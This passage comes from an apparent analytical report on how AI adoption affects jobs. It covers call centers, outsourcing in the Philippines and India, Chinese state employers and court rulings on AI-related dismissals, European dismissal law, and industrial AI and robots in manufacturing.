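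An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba did randomize access, and its results are more mixed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that agents with an AI assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings from customers, but customers came back about the same problem within three days as often as before. With the assistant, agents rated in the top fifth before the experiment got lower ratings and had more customers return. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used AI spent longer away from each conversation.

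The tool raises Alibaba's productivity on average because chats are shorter and solve problems just as often. The declines among the best agents are a reason to give it mainly to people who need it. Anyone judging the tool by customer ratings alone would have wrongly concluded that it solved more problems.

### Clerks who work for another country

In the American software company's sample, 89% of agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The company would count as an adopter in a survey of American firms, but a survey of workers would find most of the tool's users in the Philippines. The company's managers chose the tool and would decide whether to spend the savings on more support or employ fewer agents, and the company could move the contract elsewhere.

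A country with many clerical workers doesn't necessarily gain an advantage from AI, because those workers may serve foreign companies. About 75% of the Philippine outsourcing industry's clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank report described in Manila Bulletin (2025). If an American bank replaces its Philippine call center with a chatbot, the savings go to the United States and the Philippines loses export income. Similarly, HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* reports that Australia's Commonwealth Bank scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI, with the loss of hundreds of jobs.

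In 2022, the Philippine IT-BPM industry aimed to have 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It has since cut those targets to between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers and between $43.3 and $50.5 billion in revenue (Cruz, 2026, *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*). The low end of the new range is below the 1.9 million people the industry employed in 2025.

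The industry blames its lower targets on AI and on competition from countries such as Poland, Vietnam and Colombia. The old target implies revenue of $23,600 per worker, and the new ones imply $23,400 to $23,600. If the industry expected its own AI to do much more of the work at the same prices, revenue per worker should have risen. Instead, the lower jobs target comes almost entirely from lower expected sales, which is consistent with clients buying less or going elsewhere. Falling prices could also produce these figures if each agent handled more chats and clients paid less for each one.

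Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks fears about AI job losses are overdone. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his observation that Philippine call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while unemployment fell in both the Philippines and India. Slok attributes this to companies buying more customer service when AI makes it cheaper.

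The 2 million figure seems to cover the whole outsourcing industry, and much of the growth came before ChatGPT. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* gives job growth of 8.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2025, with 3.6% forecast for 2026. The national unemployment rate is also an imprecise measure of conditions in one industry, especially when the comparison starts in a pandemic year. Slok is right that there has been no collapse, though, and low pay may be part of the reason. Philippine call center workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of $2,866, so replacing them saves less.

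AI adoption looks quick in the Philippines. Two-thirds of the firms that export digital services told the World Bank they were implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen their job structure change. Industry head Jack Madrid told the Inquirer that members had found other work for entry-level staff whose jobs were affected by AI trials.

Job losses may be hard to detect because Philippine employers can suspend workers without pay or formal dismissal for up to six months. Former employees of the outsourcing company TTEC allege that they lost their jobs after the American telecommunications company Verizon ended its contract. Nobody has tied that case to AI, but it shows how a decision in the United States can lead to job losses in Cebu.

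India's figures show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret because they cover software engineers as well as back-office staff. The technology sector grew 6.1% in the year to March 2026, while its workforce grew only 2.3%, according to *AI Dampens Tech Hiring In India, 2.3% Growth in FY26 vs FY25* (Jacob, 2026). The five largest IT firms together lost 6,981 jobs. Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* attributes the hiring slowdown to both weak global demand and lasting changes in the industry.

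The largest losses appear in online freelancing. Gmyrek and colleagues summarize research by Neha Betai and Maggie Chen on one of the biggest online labor marketplaces, where most clients are in rich countries and most freelancers in developing ones. After ChatGPT's release, the number of outsourced positions fell an average of 39% and the value of contracts 48%, though a small group of workers moved into more complex and valuable tasks. Dropping a freelancer at the end of a project is much easier than closing a call center. These figures may therefore be an early sign of losses elsewhere, or they may be an extreme case.

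### Online enough to be replaced

In poorer countries, most of the clerks whose jobs AI could automate are already online, while many of the workers it could help are not. Gmyrek and colleagues found this by combining data on AI exposure with survey data on internet access in 49 countries, using a statistical model to estimate access where surveys didn't cover it. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates have jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those at-risk graduates have internet access.

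Workers in gradients 1 and 2 are less likely to have internet access. Shop assistants could use AI to check stock or answer customers' questions, and nearly all of them in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, 12% of workers have jobs exposed to AI, but only a tenth of them have internet access, so 1.2% of the workforce could use AI. Across the 49 countries, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could augment are held by workers without internet access.

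Of the workers whom AI could help, 15% cannot get online. The problem is severe in the poorest countries and much smaller elsewhere. Automation also requires more than internet access, since replacing low-paid clerks saves little money. Fewer than 3% of workers in low-income countries have jobs at risk of automation.

Poor countries' few clerical jobs matter more than their number suggests because they are among the best available. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women their first good job and many young people a chance to advance. Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries never create these jobs because AI does the work from the start. If they are right, the clerical share of employment could stay low as a country gets richer, and the mix of jobs would partly result from AI as well as influence its adoption.

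### Hiring of young office workers

Employers can cut clerical jobs without dismissing anyone. A call center that loses 60% of its agents each year loses about 5% a month, so it could shrink by 13% in under three months by not replacing those who leave. The effects of AI should therefore show up first among young people looking for work.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite a US payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed workers of the same age, after allowing for conditions at each firm. Wages changed much less.

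In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues applied a similar method to online résumé data from large firms in the United States and the EU between January 2021 and October 2025. Early-career employment shrank in both places after 2022, and shrank more in jobs more exposed to AI. Once they controlled for firm-wide shocks, the declines were about the same size in both places.

That similarity is a little surprising, because American workers use AI much more than European ones. If AI caused the declines, they should be larger in the United States. Large firms may use AI about equally in both places, which would explain the similarity. Or something else may have affected the same occupations everywhere, such as a correction after heavy hiring of programmers during the pandemic. Controlling for firm-wide shocks doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't remove a shock that affects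 one occupation in every firm.

Results from other countries differ. Bagnoli and colleagues review a British study by Klein Teeselink, which found job reductions concentrated in junior positions, mainly because firms hired less. They also review a Finnish study by Kauhanen, Maliranta and Nurmi, which used records for the whole population and found no clear difference in wages or employment between more and less exposed occupations in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Two years may be too short to show an effect, but Finnish firms were among the leaders in adopting AI, so a large, immediate effect should have appeared there.

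The European Central Bank's survey of firms, which Richmond cites, also shows little sign of job cuts. Firms using AI weren't reducing employment compared with other firms, and those using it intensively were more likely to be hiring. This may be because growing firms are more able to afford AI. A firm can also expand while hiring fewer juniors, so total employment can grow even when school leavers find fewer jobs.

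A comparison of China and Singapore suggests that employers have some choice in whether AI reduces office jobs. Caixin Global's *China vs. Singapore* (2026), a commentary on the two labor markets, describes Chinese firms hiring fewer people for routine office jobs and asking more of those they do hire. In Singapore, which is more exposed to AI, it describes stable employment and growing demand for people who can fit AI into existing work. China also had a long property slump in these years, which would have reduced office hiring even without AI. But if the contrast is real, the number of exposed office jobs in a country doesn't determine how many disappear.

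## State-owned employers and job protection

Whether an exposed office job disappears depends partly on who owns the employer and on how hard it is to dismiss people. Accounts of China often run together three different arrangements:

- **State-owned companies**, such as China's largest banks and insurers, sell goods or services like any other company.
- **Public bodies with fixed staff quotas** include government offices, state schools and public hospitals. China calls its quota system *bianzhi*. A government budget pays for each post in the quota, and the person who holds it is almost impossible to dismiss.
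- **Dismissal law** limits when any employer, including a private one, can end a contract.

A clerk at a state-owned insurer has a fairly safe job because the state is reluctant to allow layoffs at its companies. A clerk in a county education office may have the protection of a quota post, while one at a private software company is protected only by the law.

### How many people each arrangement covers

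Staff at state-owned companies are the hardest to count. *Flying high*, from the Beijing business school CKGSB, says state firms employed 56.12 million people in 2022, down from 81.02 million in 2000. These numbers match an official series for "state-owned units", which is a poor count of company staff because it includes government offices, state schools and public hospitals but leaves out many state-controlled companies that have registered as corporations.

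In China's 2023 economic census, finance, mining and utilities, three industries where state companies are strong, had 22 million workers in total (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)*, 2024). Some of them work for private firms, and state-owned builders, railways and steelmakers employ millions more. State companies probably employ tens of millions of people overall, but it's hard to be more exact.

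China's state-owned financial companies held 445.1 trillion yuan in assets at the end of 2023, and its other state-owned companies held 371.9 trillion, according to China Daily's *Value of China's State-owned assets stable in 2023* (2024). The census puts total assets at 505.9 trillion yuan in finance and 933.2 trillion in other industry and services. State-owned companies would then hold about 88% of the assets in finance and 40% elsewhere. These shares are rough because the two sources may differ in what they cover, but the state evidently dominates finance, which is mostly desk work and scores high for AI exposure.

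The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 5)* (2024) counts 27.8 million people in public management and social organizations. Government agencies, public institutions and non-profit bodies employ another 22.4 million in education and 11.1 million in health. The total of 61 million is about 10% of the 609 million people the census found working outside farming. Many of the 61 million work on ordinary contracts or for private non-profit schools, so the number of quota posts must be lower. The total is consistent with the estimate of around 50 million people on government-funded payrolls.

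That share isn't large by international standards. Government at all levels employs about one in seven American employees and about one in five French workers. China stands out for its state-owned companies. In the United States, enterprises run by state and local governments, such as water and transit systems, employed only 1.24 million people in 2024, according to *Full-time and part-time employees* (2025), a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The federal Postal Service employs more than half a million others, bringing the total to about 1% of workers. France and India fall between the United States and China. The French state owns the main electricity and railway companies, and the Indian state controls the country's largest bank and largest life insurer.

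Dismissal law covers far more people than either of the other arrangements. About 429 million people worked for registered organizations in China at the end of 2023, and the law applies to most of them, at least on paper. A Chinese employer needs a lawful reason to end a contract, while most American employers need none, according to Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher on Chinese law cited by ChinaTalk. France's Labor Code lets employers make workers redundant because of technological change if they first try to retrain or redeploy them. In India, larger factories, mines and plantations need government permission to lay people off, but an insurer's offices don't.

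### Two insurers and one AI system

Two hypothetical Chinese insurers each have 1,000 clerks and differ only in that the state owns one and private shareholders own the other. Clerical staff in China's larger firms earned an average of 94,936 yuan in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. At the rates ChinaTalk lists, employers pay at least another 27% in pension, medical and housing contributions, so each clerk costs about 120,000 yuan a year.

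Suppose a software company offers both insurers a system that reads claim forms and fills in records. It costs 12 million yuan a year and saves a fifth of the clerks' time, which is equal to the work of 200 people and worth 24 million yuan.

The private insurer can employ 200 fewer clerks and save 12 million yuan a year after paying for the system. The state insurer may not be able to cut those jobs. An observer quoted by CKGSB says Beijing can easily order state firms not to lay off staff when the economy slows, as it did under zero-COVID. If the state insurer has to keep all 1,000 clerks, it spends 12 million yuan a year on the system without reducing its wage bill. The system then pays for itself only if the clerks use the freed hours for work worth at least half their wages for those hours, such as settling claims sooner or catching more fraud.

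Employers ordered not to lay off staff can still shrink by not replacing people who leave, but this can take years. A call center with high turnover can shrink this way in months, but at a state insurer where 4% of clerks leave each year, a 20% cut takes five and a half years. If the government also tells the insurer to hire graduates, the cut may never happen.

The state insurer has some advantages. An official can order it to adopt AI, and its managers gain by reporting quickly that they have done so. It can also borrow cheaply, but the saving is small. Paying 3% interest instead of 5% on a 30 million yuan loan to set up the system saves 600,000 yuan a year, compared with the 24 million at stake in wages. The insurer may also have decades of customer records, which would be very valuable if they were in a usable form.

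Some state-owned firms share the civil service's habits of secrecy and paperwork, which make their records harder to use. An insurer that can't send customer files to an outside cloud has to run AI on its own computers. Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, make this possible, but the insurer still has to scan its paper records.

Job security might also make the clerks more willing to help install such a system. Installing it well requires them to explain how they handle odd cases, and people have little reason to do this if they will lose their jobs as a result. The fear is real in China. A developer there made a program called colleague.skill, which is meant to "distill" coworkers so that they stay useful to the company after AI has replaced them. Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) mentions a company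 in Shandong that used an AI replica of a former employee to continue that person's work.

These incentives suggest that the state insurer will adopt AI at least as early as the private one, and probably announce it earlier. Its use of AI will intensify more slowly, because nobody's budget depends on the clerks working differently. It will save less money, and any gains in service will depend heavily on whether managers find worthwhile work for the clerks.

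### What state employers have done so far

Within three weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, China's three state-owned telecommunications operators had all announced that they were offering it, which is quick for companies of their size. Private cloud providers such as Alibaba and Tencent did so in the same weeks, so state ownership doesn't seem to have made much difference to speed. Connecting a free model to an existing cloud service also takes little effort compared with changing how a company handles claims or repairs.

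Evidence on AI use in the public sector is mostly anecdotal. One person told ChinaTalk that civil servants hoping for promotion seem especially keen on AI, because much of their work is writing formulaic documents that restate approved talking points. Bob Chen, an investor who once did economic research for the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks it is a mistake to see quota jobs as replaceable paper-pushing, because most of the work is dealing with people, including residents, other agencies and superiors. If he is right, AI can write the reports but leaves most of the job unchanged, so a civil servant may use it every day without the office producing much more.

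Figures for industry as a whole don't separate state-owned from private companies. The market research firm IDC found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier, according to *China workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Naharnet. Such a steep rise could mean that many companies have only just started using AI, or have started using the label more broadly.

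Splitting IDC's figure by ownership wouldn't isolate the effect of ownership, because state companies tend to be large, and large firms everywhere adopt AI sooner. A useful comparison would match state and private firms of similar size in the same industry, then follow their output per worker for several years before and after each adopted AI. It would also need to separate firms that cut staff from firms that didn't. If state firms adopted AI as quickly as private firms but their output per worker rose less, that would support the prediction from the two insurers.

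State ownership protects jobs in China less than it appears to. Employment in state-owned units fell by 31% between 2000 and 2022. Some of that drop was reclassification, because companies that became corporations left the category, but state firms also laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century. Beijing accepted a great deal of hardship then because it wanted more efficient companies. It could do so again, and the shrinking workforce would make that decision easier. For now, though, state-owned companies are a convenient way to keep people employed when the economy is weak.

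### The argument that fear of unrest slows AI

Scanlon extends the argument from state companies to the whole economy. The Communist Party bases its claim to rule on rising living standards, and it fears protests, strikes and online anger. Local officials therefore respond to complaints more than outsiders expect. In field experiments that Scanlon cites, governments replied to 36% of local queries in China, compared with 22% in the United States. Officials under pressure to meet the AI Plus targets will also hear from people who lose their jobs to AI, and may give way to them.

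The clearest example comes from Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the city in mid-2024 to restrict Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service run by the internet company Baidu. The dispute spread across social media, and the authorities then froze approvals for new vehicles and stopped the service from expanding to more cities for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect couriers' jobs. This is one person's account, so it is weaker evidence than the Wuhan freeze.

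According to ChinaTalk, Xinhua once compared opponents of driverless cars to sock knitters who smash a knitting machine. As drivers' anger persisted, state outlets began to treat their worries as a legitimate problem for the government.

Both of Scanlon's examples involve vehicles replacing drivers. Drivers in one city know one another, can see the machine that threatens them, and can block a road. Office workers who lose their jobs to software are spread over hundreds of companies and may never learn whether AI was the reason. Selena Guo, who researches technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that most white-collar workers are busy competing with their peers for jobs. Fear of unrest is therefore more likely to slow driverless taxis and delivery robots than software that processes claims. This matters because the case for China relies heavily on AI in the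 physical world.

Scanlon also cites the government's plans as evidence. The AI Plus directive tells officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and to steer innovation toward uses that create jobs. In January 2026 the labor ministry promised a separate document on AI and employment. Risk assessments slow a company down only if someone can refuse it permission, and a proposal to the national legislature two months later suggests that the checks were weak. Ma Yide, a deputy, called for a system to assess AI's effects on jobs, and *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* notes that China still lacked systematic early warning of them.

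### The dismissal rulings

Chinese courts and arbitration panels have made it hard for employers to legally justify dismissing someone because of AI. The first prominent case concerned a Beijing worker who collected map data. A labor arbitration panel decided the case, although Scanlon describes it as a court ruling. The city's labor bureau published the decision as a model case in December 2025. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and couldn't pass the risk of that choice on to an employee.

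The second case went further up the legal system. Zhou, a quality supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou went to arbitration for more and won. The company then sued, lost, appealed, and lost again in April 2026 at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

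The dispute was about the meaning of a phrase in the Labor Contract Law, which allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes it impossible to carry out. The court held that the phrase covers events such as a relocation or a merger, but not AI taking over a task. It also held that a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative. But a company that offered retraining and a similar salary might well be allowed to replace the worker's old job with software.

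In a third case, published in June 2026, a Guangzhou court ruled for a graphic designer named Wei whose work AI had taken over. The company had paid 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

Three cases matter even in a country with hundreds of millions of employees because Chinese authorities choose which rulings to publicize. ChinaTalk explains that Beijing uses a "representative case" to signal what it wants from other courts. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) that people are now much more willing to sue.

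The weak point in job protection is that severance can be small compared with what an employer saves by cutting a job. Chinese law sets severance at one month's pay for each year of service and doubles it when the dismissal is unlawful. A clerk on the average salary with five years' service would receive about 40,000 yuan, or about 79,000 if dismissed unlawfully. The insurer saves 120,000 yuan a year by cutting that clerk's job, so even if it dismisses the clerk unlawfully and loses in court, it recovers the payment in eight months, legal fees aside. A wrongly dismissed worker can also ask for the job back, which would cost the company more, but few people want to return to an employer they have just taken to court.

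### Whether the protection works

Layoffs have continued despite the rulings. The August 2026 Associated Press report describes a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. The report doesn't establish how much of this was due to AI, since China's economy is slow and companies are looking for savings anyway.

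The rulings also leave many people unprotected. A part-time translator in Chengdu told the AP that pay in the trade had fallen by more than half over some years. No one dismissed the translator, so there is no dismissal to challenge in court. Freelancers and people who were never hired are in the same position. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its labor laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so.

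State direction can also speed up adoption. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the AP that AI may reach some fields sooner in China than elsewhere because the government is keen to spread it. The same officials are promoting AI and protecting jobs, and a company can satisfy both aims by adopting AI and keeping its staff. Scanlon expects the two aims to conflict but leaves open whether this will ultimately slow diffusion. The evidence so far fits a narrower claim, that the government will interrupt a particular use of AI when a large, organized group of workers objects publicly.

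### What Europe suggests about job protection

European countries have had strict dismissal laws for decades, so they offer a partial test of whether such laws reduce useful AI adoption. One would expect a reduction, since employers save less money with AI if they can't cut staff. Sadun also raised labor law as a possible reason for weak encouragement of AI use in Europe.

Stricter job protection doesn't consistently go with lower AI use across countries. A Dutch employer needs approval from a government agency or a court for most dismissals, while British law is much looser. Yet Dutch and British workers spend about the same share of their working hours using AI, roughly half the American share. Sweden also protects jobs more than Britain does, but differences in workers and firms explain all of Sweden's adoption gap with the United States and none of Britain's. If dismissal law were the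 main thing slowing adoption, those differences should explain more of Britain's gap than of Sweden's.

Germany, France and Italy better fit the expectation that strict job protection slows AI adoption. All three have strict dismissal laws and low AI use, and the characteristics of their workers and firms only partly explain the gap in use. With only six countries to compare, differences in management could easily mask a moderate effect of dismissal law. The evidence rules out only the claim that strict protection always means slow adoption.

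Job protection might instead change what employers use AI for. Employers who can't replace workers may try to make them more productive. The Netherlands and Sweden seem to support this, since both have strict dismissal laws and relatively heavy AI use. But they also have many of the jobs that Richmond expects to grow with AI, so they might have ended up with more augmentation under any law. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from a country that changed its dismissal law while its job mix stayed the same.

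The extra cost of keeping people also depends on how fast a business grows. The insurer in the earlier example loses 4% of its clerks a year and needs a fifth fewer of them. If its business grows by 4% a year, it will have work for all its remaining clerks in under three years, compared with five and a half years without growth. A ban on layoffs delays the savings from AI in a growing company, which gives managers time to learn where AI helps, but in a stagnant company it can remove most of the reason to adopt AI.

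Protecting existing jobs may make it harder for young people to find work. If European employers can't easily dismiss experienced staff, they may hire fewer people instead. This may be one reason Bagnoli and colleagues found similar declines in early-career employment in the EU and the United States. In China, where nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026, rulings that make existing staff more expensive to dismiss could have the same effect. Guo told ChinaTalk that the cost of social insurance already leads Chinese employers to use interns, outsourcing and AI rather than hire.

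## Manufacturing

A steelworks' ownership may affect how easily it can cut staff, but most of its staff handle steel rather than the text that chatbots process. A country with a large manufacturing workforce might therefore adopt AI slowly, or it might adopt AI at about the same pace as other countries but use a different kind.

Arguments about AI in factories often mix up three technologies:

- **Generative AI in the offices** helps a factory's buyers, accountants and sales staff in the same way as anyone else's.
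- **Industrial AI on the line** checks parts, predicts breakdowns and adjusts machines.
- **Robots** weld, paint and move things. Many follow a fixed program and contain no AI, so a welding arm can repeat the same path for ten years without learning anything.

### How AI saves money on the line

Manufacturers can use AI for visual inspection, for example to catch scratched phone casings before installing the screens.

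1. Engineers fix cameras and lights above the line to photograph every casing from the same angle.
2. Inspectors collect thousands of photos and label each casing as good or defective.
3. A model learns from the labeled photos what a defect looks like.
4. The model scores each new casing, and a mechanical arm pushes the doubtful ones aside for a person to check.

The factory then needs fewer inspectors and stops putting expensive screens into casings it will have to throw away. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang et al., 2025) points out that training such a model is a large fixed cost, which the factory spreads over every unit it makes. A plant that makes ten million casings a year pays far less per casing for the model than one that makes ten thousand.

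Photos of defects can be hard to get. If one casing in 2,000 has a scratch, the factory has to make two million casings to collect 1,000 photos of scratches. If the model also wrongly flags 1% of the good casings on a line that makes 10,000 a day, people have to recheck about 100 good casings as well as the scratched ones. That is still much less work than looking at all 10,000.

Predictive maintenance uses readings from a machine to estimate when it will break. Sensors record a pump's vibration, temperature and power use, and a model learns which patterns preceded past breakdowns. When one of those patterns reappears, the maintenance team can replace the worn part during a planned stop. In an invented example, if a stopped line loses $10,000 an hour and a correct warning replaces an eight-hour emergency repair with a two-hour planned one, the warning saves $60,000. Old machines need sensors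 first, and the model needs a record of failures, which a well-run factory may not have.

Process control adjusts machines while they run. It suits products such as steel, glass and chemicals, where a slightly wrong temperature can spoil a whole batch. An AI model learns from past runs how temperature, speed and pressure affect quality, then recommends settings or changes them itself. Much of the saving comes from energy and materials rather than labor. The factory needs sensors throughout the process, test results matched to the settings that produced them, and machines that accept instructions from software. Because a bad setting can damage a furnace, cautious manufacturers have the model advise an operator before they let it take control.

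A manufacturer's purchasing office can use a chatbot as soon as it buys a subscription, because emails to suppliers look much the same everywhere. Factory products vary far more, from phone casings to gearboxes. Even two lines making the same casing may have different cameras, lighting and machines, and a model trained on one can fail on the other. Each site therefore needs its own sensors, data and tests. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play." AI that writes software should make it cheaper to connect a model to a factory's machines, but people still have to mount the cameras and collect the photos.

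### What a factory could save

In an invented example, a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 250 work at desks and 750 on the line.

- **Generative AI alone:** It saves desk staff 10% of their time and line staff none. The saving is equal to the work of 25 people, or 2.5% of the factory's labor.
- **With an inspection system:** Of the 750 line workers, 60 inspect parts. The system does 70% of their work, equal to 42 people, but five people have to look after it. The net saving is 37 people, or 3.7%, which brings the total to 6.2%.

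An insurer whose staff all work at desks would save 10% from generative AI alone. The factory would save 2.5% from the same tool and a little over 6% once it adds inspection. The saving from inspection depends on the number of inspectors. With 20 inspectors instead of 60, the system would save the work of only nine people.

The inspection system also costs much more than chatbot subscriptions, which come to $75,000 a year for 250 people at $300 each. Suppose the system costs $2 million to install and $200,000 a year to run. If a line worker costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself in about a year. At $15,000 per worker, it takes more than five and a half years. A factory in a low-wage country could probably install the system for less, but even at half the price it would take more than two years to pay for itself. Low wages therefore weaken the case for industrial AI, as they do for automating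 clerical work.

### How many manufacturers use AI

Digit's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* gives an AI adoption rate of 12.6% for U.S. manufacturers, with 17.4% planning to adopt. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all U.S. firms were using AI in some business function in early May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Digit is a software vendor, so its figure is weaker evidence than the Census Bureau's, but it fits the pattern in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper that finds the highest rates in large firms and in sectors that depend on specialized knowledge.

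In the EU, 20% of firms used AI in 2025. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports rates of more than 60% in information and communication, 40% in professional and scientific services, and generally below 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* puts manufacturing at 17.3%. It dates that figure to 2024, but its figures for other sectors look like those for 2025, so manufacturing was probably slightly below the EU average.

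The closest Chinese figure is from IDC, which found that 47.5% of industrial companies used AI models and agents in 2025. Telling whether China's factories are behind its offices would require a figure for offices collected in the same way.

The European rates can be used for a rough test of whether a large manufacturing sector slows a country's AI adoption. If ten of every 100 firms were manufacturers instead of average firms, national adoption would fall by about 0.3 percentage points (0.1 × 2.7). It would fall by more than four points if those ten firms would otherwise have been in information and communication, and rise by at least half a point if they would otherwise have been builders or hauliers.

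The effect of a large manufacturing workforce on AI adoption depends on what other work factory workers might do. In Germany, many of them might otherwise work in offices, so a large manufacturing workforce probably lowers adoption a little. In China, they might otherwise farm, work in construction or deliver meals, so it probably raises adoption.

Among the five large American industries covered by the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), manufacturing had the fastest year-on-year growth in the share of workers using generative AI for their job, though finance and professional services still had the highest rates. Some catching up is unsurprising, since factories employ many accountants and engineers.

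Industrial AI is harder to count. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of American plants used some AI in 2021, well above Digit's 12.6% for a later date. The gap probably reflects differences in measurement rather than a fall in AI use. The 2021 survey counted plants rather than firms, and defined AI broadly enough to include any machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and makes predictions from what it learns. A manager asked about AI in 2026 may think of chatbots and overlook a camera that has checked welds since 2019.

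Most American plants therefore used no AI in 2021, and adoption weighted by how intensively plants used it was far below 22.8%. Managers most often cited cost and having no use for AI as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. Larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use AI, but plants that were already more productive weren't. OECD researchers also describe AI adoption by EU manufacturers as modest and highly fragmented.

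### Robots and the claim about China

China is far ahead in robot installations. The table's 2025 installation figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of the industry body's latest annual report. The last column gives robot density, the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Those figures come from the same annual report, as cited in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, a Spanish trade article.

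| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | 469 |
| India | Almost 10,500 | Not given |

China installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined in each year from 2023 to 2025. Its share was 51% in 2023, according to Liu (2025) in *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*, and 54% in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. The latest report gives a share of 59% for 2025. Installations in the EU fell by 11% that year, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

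However, the claim covers only new robots. China had around 2 million robots in use at the end of 2024, about 44% of the world total. That total was about 4.6 million, which follows from the 5 million in use a year later, after growth of 9%.

China's robot density is below that of the United States and less than half of Germany's. Older articles often rank China much higher because the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put it third for 2023, about level with Germany and Japan. The federation then switched to updated Chinese employment data, and China ranked 22nd for 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 employees, and is now 19th.

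The change makes sense because some Chinese employment figures miss many workers. China has 2 million robots, so a density of 166 per 10,000 workers implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. Germany's density for the same year, 449, would imply only about 45 million in China, which is far too few.

China installed about 30 new robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, and the United States installed about 31. China's lead in total installations comes from having nearly ten times as many factory workers, 120 million compared with roughly 12.5 million. China's robot density rose faster, by 147% between 2020 and 2025, probably because a larger share of American purchases replace old machines.

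None of these figures measures AI. In May 2026, the International Federation of Robotics expected AI to come into wide use in traditional industrial robots only over the next five to ten years. Still, a factory with modern robots already has sensors, digital controls and engineers who understand them, so adding AI there should be easier than in a workshop of hand-operated machines.

### Productivity falls before it rises

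McElheran and colleagues have the best evidence on what AI does for factories. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey American manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with official records on tens of thousands of these businesses over nearly a decade. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the results are about industrial AI rather than chatbots.

Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. After adjusting for many other differences, the researchers found that plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning they produced less from the same amount of labor, machinery and materials. If better-run plants adopted AI first, as might be expected, that would make AI look better, so it wouldn't explain the lower productivity.

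The researchers also tried to isolate the causal effect of AI adoption using an instrumental variable. They compared plants by whether a lack of AI skills had held them back from adopting AI, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having those skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. Its direction is easier to trust than its size, because the method assumes that AI skills affect productivity only through AI.

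Some of the losses are visible inside the plants, where greater AI use came with more half-finished goods on the floor, more robot purchases and staff cuts. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had been working, such as lean production, which keeps stocks small and has workers deal with problems as they arise.

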